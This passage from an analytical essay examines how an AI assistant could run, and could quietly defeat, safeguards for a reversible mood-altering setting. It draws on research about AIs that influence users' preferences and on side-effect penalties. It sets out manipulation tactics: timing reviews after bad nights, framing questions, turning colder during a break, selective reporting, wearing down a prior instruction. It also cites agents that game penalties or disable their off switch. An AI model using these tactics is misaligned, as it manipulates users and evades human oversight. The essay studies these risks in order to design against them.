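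Gergel and Owen associate a person's true self with values that stay fairly consistent over the years, except when illness interrupts them. P is well for most of his life, so this standard favours the instructions he gives when well. But after Mara has been content for ten years, the same standard may favour her contented self, and her old worries will look like the interruption.

Gambling self-exclusion is a more promising model because nobody has to find Mara ill or incapable. A company could supply the setting for a year at a time and refuse to run it for four weeks between periods, whatever its customers said. Mara would know this when she signed up. The comparison isn't exact, because the break would take away Mara's state of mind, which a betting ban doesn't do to a gambler. If the setting ran on an implant, the company would also be changing what happened inside her brain against her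 wishes at the time. For someone with severe depression, the break could be dangerous.

For a healthy adult whose old mood was bearable, a short break agreed in advance seems easier to defend than forced treatment. The break would still fail if she could buy the same setting from another supplier that day, so suppliers would need a shared register like the one that covers Britain's licensed gambling sites.

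## How an AI could run a reversibility requirement, and how it could defeat one

A shared register could stop Mara from buying the same setting elsewhere during her break, but someone would still have to run the break. Her AI assistant is the obvious candidate, since it offered her the setting and talks to her every day. It could keep her original list, ask her the same questions with the setting on and off, and notice that she hasn't rung her sister since March. Meier and D'Sa worried that comparing a patient's answers with the device on and off would take too much of clinicians' time. An assistant could make that comparison for thousands of people at little expense.

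But the assistant's success may depend on her answer. Suppose its designers train it on how satisfied Mara says she is, and she rates a week at 9 out of 10 with the setting on and 4 with it off. If she renews after a four-week break, the year's total falls by 20 points, and if she stops for good, it falls by 260. Training that rewards a higher total therefore favours anything that makes her renew, such as holding the review after a bad night or opening it with her happiest memories of the year. This can happen without the designers intending it or the assistant telling her anything false.

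Surgeons and drug companies can also profit when a patient stays on a treatment. But unlike an electrode, the assistant that controls Mara's mood also takes part in the conversation in which she judges it. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which conversations with chatbots shifted people's moral judgements in a chosen direction, and the shifts persisted for 14 days. Users may not notice such influence, according to the paper. A two-week washout could therefore clear the setting's effects but leave the assistant's influence on what Mara values, particularly if they kept talking throughout.

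### A model in which the AI can change its judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from a *Markov decision process*, the standard description of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state, and a *reward function* that scores each step. When researchers use it to represent what a person wants, they normally assume that the reward function never changes.

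Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them, R_θ. Here θ is the person's *cognitive state*, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how she scores the AI's actions. The rule for what happens next then covers the person as well as the world:

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

This is the probability that the world moves to state sₜ₊₁ and the person to cognitive state θₜ₊₁ after the AI takes action aₜ. Because the action affects θ, the AI can change the person who will score its later actions.

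In one of their examples, an AI chooses at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob scores seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he believes them, he scores seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. Suppose the AI maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and leaving him alone earns 30. The AI would therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist, although he objects strongly at the start. Over two steps the totals are 0 and 20, so the AI would leave him alone.

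Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about changes that nobody can reverse. If a person would on average give higher scores after the change than any she would give without it, an AI that adds up her scores will bring about the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. Mara can go back, but this doesn't remove the incentive, because such an AI has no reason to take her back.

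Making the AI plan less far ahead would help only sometimes. The AI could no longer influence people in ways that take many steps or whose rewards come late. But a recommender that considers only the next click will show clickbait, even though this disillusions users and lowers their later scores. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

A more basic difficulty is that the same numbers can describe a case in which influence seems welcome. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised, she wants the nudges. Carroll and colleagues give this example exactly the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but forbid the other AI to convert Bob, yet any formula based only on the scores must treat the two cases alike. Someone who thinks Mara's setting improved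 her will compare her to Diana, and a critic will compare her to Bob.

### Eight objectives, and what each would do for Mara

If a person's judgement changes, designers have to decide which of her judgements the AI should serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. The last column of the table applies each one to a case they do not discuss, in which Mara's setting has been on for a year and has turned out badly by her original standards.

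| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness | Result for Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy | Stays on |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection | Stays on |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in old values and can make her miserable | Goes off |
| Natural shifts reward | The one she would have had without the AI | Gives up on improving her judgement, and can still permit bad influence | Goes off |
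| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how it develops | Often allows only inaction | Never starts |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no regard for later | Permits influence that pays at once, and limits what the AI can do | Stays on |
| Privileged reward | One that the designers select | The designers may select wrongly | Depends on their choice |
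| ParetoUD | Every judgement she could come to have | Often allows only inaction | No verdict |

Training a recommender system on clicks resembles the real-time objective, because users click on what they want at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers is closer to the final objective, and it can reward flattery for the same reason that Bob's AI converts him.

The initial objective looks safest for Mara, but its safety depends on when the designers ask her what she wants. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining the AI on a person's updated wishes may not end a lock-in, because the person may again say they want to stay as they are. If the designers first asked Mara after a year of contentment, the AI would learn to keep her content. They would have to ask her in the off-state, as the renewal protocol already requires.

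*ParetoUD* is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The AI may follow a policy only if every version of the person it could bring about would judge the policy at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among these policies, it must choose one such that any policy better for one version would be worse for another. In Bob's case only inaction qualifies, because his natural self objects to any conspiracy theories.

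For Mara, the rule has the opposite defect. In the two-year example, each year with the setting on is worth 1.2 on average by her original standards and 10 by her contented ones. Both values are above zero, so the AI may turn the setting on. Leaving it on for both years is worth 2.4 by her original standards and 20 by her contented ones. Stopping after the first year if that year goes badly is worth 7.2 and 16. Each plan is better by one set of standards, so the rule permits both. It therefore doesn't settle whether to stop, which a reversibility requirement has to do.

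Carroll and colleagues use very small examples, and their model assumes that the designers already know every reward function a person might have. They think this assumption strengthens their conclusion, since the problem remains even when the designers know exactly what the person wants at each moment.

### What later work has added

In the model, Bob can score what the AI shows him but has no direct way to score how he came to change his mind. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) had already argued in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people have *preference-change preferences*, or wishes about how their preferences form. They cite the view that subliminal methods are wrong because they prevent a person from understanding why she wants what she wants. Mara would have no such complaint about her setting, which the assistant described truthfully, but she might have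 one about a review that the assistant deliberately scheduled for the morning after a sleepless night.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose governing how an AI influences preferences over time instead of trying to prevent the influence. They think ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, since inaction always satisfies it. Under their proposal, the AI pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being within five limits. It must not put her urges, goals and values into lasting conflict. She must be able to endorse the whole course of events, judging by the preferences she ends up with. The AI's influence must stay within a budget, it must not add to her factual errors, and it should preserve her options when it is unsure what she wants.

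Mara's setting would easily satisfy three of these limits. Because she is content, she has few inner conflicts. She also knows the facts and, given her final preferences, approves of everything that happened. The limit on endorsement is weakest for self-entrenching interventions, because they have shaped the preferences it relies on.

The budget on influence is more promising:

Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) < δ_max for every t

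Here Δ(t) is the distance at time *t* between the preferences designers expect under the AI's policy and those they expect under a comparison policy, such as minimal intervention. *B* limits the total influence and δ_max limits its speed. A setting that ended Mara's worry in one evening might well exceed δ_max, however pleased she was, but so might a good treatment for severe depression. Kanwal and Tran concede that no intervention is an inadequate baseline in cases such as addiction, where a person's existing preferences do harm.

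They also model the AI's actions separately from how it presents information and frames options. This could help an auditor tell whether Mara's answers changed because of the setting or because of how the assistant ran the review. But the paper is a sketch that reports no experiment and leaves open how to measure preferences and how large the budget should be.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that personal assistants may acquire hidden incentives to make their users' preferences more predictable, and a person who is content with everything is very predictable. The paper also notes the philosophical case against freezing people's preferences, which would count against an assistant that held Mara forever to a list she wrote at 40.

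Such influence is hard to detect after the fact. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real conversations with AI can disempower users, includes instructions for labelling cases in which an AI has distorted someone's values. The instructions require explicit evidence that the user connects her regret or discomfort to the AI. This sensibly avoids counting every change of mind as manipulation, but a reviewer following the instructions would miss Mara's case because she has no regret to express.

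### A penalty for losing access to earlier states

Engineers could penalise an AI for making earlier states hard to restore, instead of deciding which of Mara's judgements to serve. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) develops such a penalty. It is meant to stop a robot from breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room, even if nobody has mentioned vases.

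At each step, the agent's reward is its score for the task minus β times a penalty, where β sets how much the penalty matters. To calculate the penalty, the designers first define how reachable a state *y* is from a state *x*:

R(x; y) = max_π E[γᴺ]

*N* is the number of steps from *x* to *y* under a policy π, and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. The maximum selects the policy that gives the highest value. If γ is 1, R is the probability of ever reaching *y* under the best policy. If γ is below 1, reaching *y* in more steps counts for less.

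The designers then compare the present state *s* with a comparison state *s′*, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The *relative reachability* penalty is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where |S| is the number of states. For each state *y*, the formula takes any loss of reachability compared with *s′*, and then it averages the losses over all states. Breaking a hundred vases therefore incurs a larger penalty than breaking one. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, in small grid worlds, agents with this penalty learned to push a box aside instead of into a corner from which they could not recover it.

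Suppose Mara's world has two states, "off" and "on", and the assistant can switch between them in one step. The comparison state is "off", and γ is 0.99, a value used in the experiments. The reachability of "off" is 1 from "off" and 0.99 from "on", a loss of 0.01. There is no loss in the reachability of "on", so the penalty, averaged over the two states, is 0.005. If γ were 1, the penalty would be zero. If a surgeon had produced the same contentment with a lesion, "off" would be unreachable and the penalty would be 0.5, a hundred times larger.

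The penalty is tiny because the formula uses the best route back, whether or not anyone will take it. If Mara were the only one who could press the switch, a model that included her reluctance might give a much higher penalty. But careful designers would probably give the assistant a switch too. The best route back would then be for the assistant to press its switch, and the penalty would fall almost to zero again.

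One repair would be to calculate reachability from the route people are likely to take instead of the best route. If each step is a day and the chance that anyone switches the setting off on a given day is 1 in 1,000, the reachability of "off" drops to about 0.09. The penalty rises to about 0.45, nearly as high as for the lesion. This repair goes beyond Krakovna and colleagues' proposal, and it would wrongly penalise a cure for back pain too, since nobody tries to get back pain again. A better version would use the follow-up study proposed earlier and count only users whose lives had gone badly by their own original standards.

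Krakovna and colleagues' discount also reflects how long a return takes but not how unpleasant it is, so a painful withdrawal would count the same as an easy one of equal length. They list this gap for future work.

Penalties can also create bad incentives. In one experiment, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reached the end and broke. Some agents took the vase off, collected the reward and then put it back on the belt to break, because it would have broken without them. An assistant with a similar penalty might relieve someone's depression, collect its reward and then bring the depression back. Krakovna and colleagues removed this incentive by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step. In another test, some agents disabled their own off switch to finish the task.

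### Four rules for ending the intervention

The possible safeguards for Mara amount to four rules for ending the setting. The table compares what each rule depends on if an AI runs it. The ideas in the last column come from existing law, medicine or research, but the assessment of what an AI could influence is an argument, and nobody has yet tested it on a setting like Mara's.

| Rule | Whose motive it relies on | What the AI could still influence | Origin of the rule |
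|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out switch | Mara's, with the setting on | Whether she thinks about leaving, how leaving sounds, and whether her request takes effect | Consumer law and medical practice |
| Expiry unless she renews in the off-state | Nobody's to stop; Mara's, in her old mood, to restart | The date, the washout length, the questions, and how bad the off-state feels | Extends the practice of asking patients in both device states |
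| Trigger held by an outside party | That party's | Who the party is and what evidence they receive | Clinicians' control of brain stimulators |
| Prior instruction | Mara's before she starts, and that of whoever carries it out | The wording, whether its conditions count as met, and later amendments | Self-binding directives in psychiatry |

The AI would have to do the least to defeat the opt-out switch, because Mara's contentment already keeps her from using it. If she did ask to leave, the assistant could still obstruct her, as the assistant in Yang's experiment did when it replaced a cancellation with a suspension.

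With automatic expiry, the setting ends whether or not anyone wants it to, so an AI that favours the setting would have to influence the review instead. It could propose a three-day washout, so that Mara decided while she felt worst. It could also make the time off harsher without touching the setting. If it were usually warm and attentive but became brisk and formal for four weeks, she might blame her loneliness on her old mood. In the Kirk trials, a warmer manner made people somewhat sadder to lose a chatbot, so a change of manner could plausibly affect how she felt about the break.

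Even moderate influence from the assistant could make the review too unreliable to justify starting the setting. In the earlier calculation, waiting was worth 6, and starting was worth about 6.3 if Mara, in her old mood, rejected 90 per cent of settings that had gone badly. If the assistant's framing reduced her rejections to 50 per cent, probably without her knowing, starting would be worth only about 4.5, and she would do better to wait.

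An outside party has motives that the setting hasn't altered, but an AI that helps Mara choose one could suggest a friend she met last year, who has known only the contented Mara. Her sister would notice much more, though she has an interest in getting Mara's attention back. Whoever holds the trigger may also rely on the AI for information. The AI could accurately report each month that Mara is sleeping well, working hard and in good spirits, without mentioning her sister.

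An AI assistant could defeat Mara's prior instruction by helping her lose interest in it until she cancels it herself, even though the instruction seems harder to influence because she writes it before she starts. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI that gets round an instruction in this way. Alice asks her assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She later asks it to disregard the instruction and order fast food, and it does, by which time she is truly satisfied.

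These weaknesses are a reason to divide the work. The assistant could run the setting and collect facts, but an independent body would fix the review date and washout length before Mara started, write the questions and choose who asked them. A second AI could conduct the interview if its training did not reward either answer. Mara could amend her instruction only in the off-state. The assistant's designers could also avoid training it on her satisfaction during the break or on whether she renews. The assistant would still influence Mara during the other 48 weeks of the year, and might gradually persuade her that her sister was never good for her.

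Automatic expiry with an independent review is the best of the four rules for a healthy adult, but it is unpleasant for her every time it works.

### Is it cruel to make happy people stop?

Critics of scheduled breaks can fairly say that the breaks make people suffer just to carry out a check. Mara understands her situation, harms nobody by any standard the law would recognise, and would like to be left alone. The break would certainly cause her four weeks of worry, but it might reveal no harm. Doctors don't take patients off painkillers every year to find out whether they still dislike pain. Insisting on the break because of what Mara wrote beforehand lets her earlier, anxious self overrule her present, happy one, even though her whole purpose then was to stop being anxious.

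Some of Carroll and colleagues' examples support this complaint. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI serving that ambition encourages him until he succeeds. He then hates the life, but the AI keeps him at it because it still uses the standards he had at the start. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that nudging Diana may be paternalistic, since she may be right that she doesn't want to be bothered. Bringing back someone's sleepless nights imposes far more on them than suggesting a run.

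The strength of the objection depends partly on how many people a break helps. Suppose 1,000 people have used the setting for a year, and it suits 600 of them and harms 400. By their original standards, each year of use is worth +10 points to a person it suits and −12 to a person it harms. A four-week break loses the 600 about 460 points in total. If the review leads 90 per cent of the 400 to stop, the break spares the 400 about 4,360 points over the following year. At the next annual break, only 40 of the 400 are still using the setting. A second break gains them about 440 points over the year, slightly less than the 600 lose. On these invented figures, the first break does much more good than harm. Repeating it every year is hard to justify unless new harms keep appearing or the remaining bad cases would otherwise last for many years.

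The calculation assumes that the original standards are the right ones. Users lose from every break by the standards they hold while contented, even when the break leads someone to stop. A person who thinks only present happiness matters will therefore reject even the first break, whatever numbers are used. Someone who thinks losing a sister matters whether or not Mara minds can accept a month of worry in order to find out.

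Those who accept that drawback can still try to reduce it. Doctors already taper drugs to soften withdrawal, and a review could use a partial return similarly. The independent reviewer might lower Mara's setting by a third, wait, and ask about her sister, going further only if her answers began to change. This would spare many people a full return, but it might restore Mara's bad nights before it restored her concern for other people. If her answers stayed the same, the reviewer couldn't be sure whether she endorsed the setting or was still too comfortable to object. No trial has tested this use of a partial return.

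If Mara agrees to the break beforehand, that partly answers the charge of paternalism, because she would be setting the limit herself, like a gambler who bars himself from a casino. The agreement is most convincing if she could have bought a version without breaks and chose not to, because otherwise the supplier has set the terms. It should also fix the length and number of breaks, so that nobody can keep extending them until they get the answer they expect.

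People whose baseline was severe suffering should be exempt from compulsory full returns to it, because Holtzheimer's trial showed that such returns can be dangerous. Regular contact with a doctor and relatives, and small reductions where they are safe, would give weaker evidence at much lower risk. For someone like the Brisbane man, whose elation went well beyond relief from depression, the reviewer could lower only the excess elation.

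An exemption would give an AI another way to defeat the requirement. If the assistant decided who qualified, it might describe Mara's old worry as severe anxiety after a year of hearing her say how dreadful it used to be. A doctor independent of the supplier should therefore decide before the setting starts, based on her condition at the time and her medical history.
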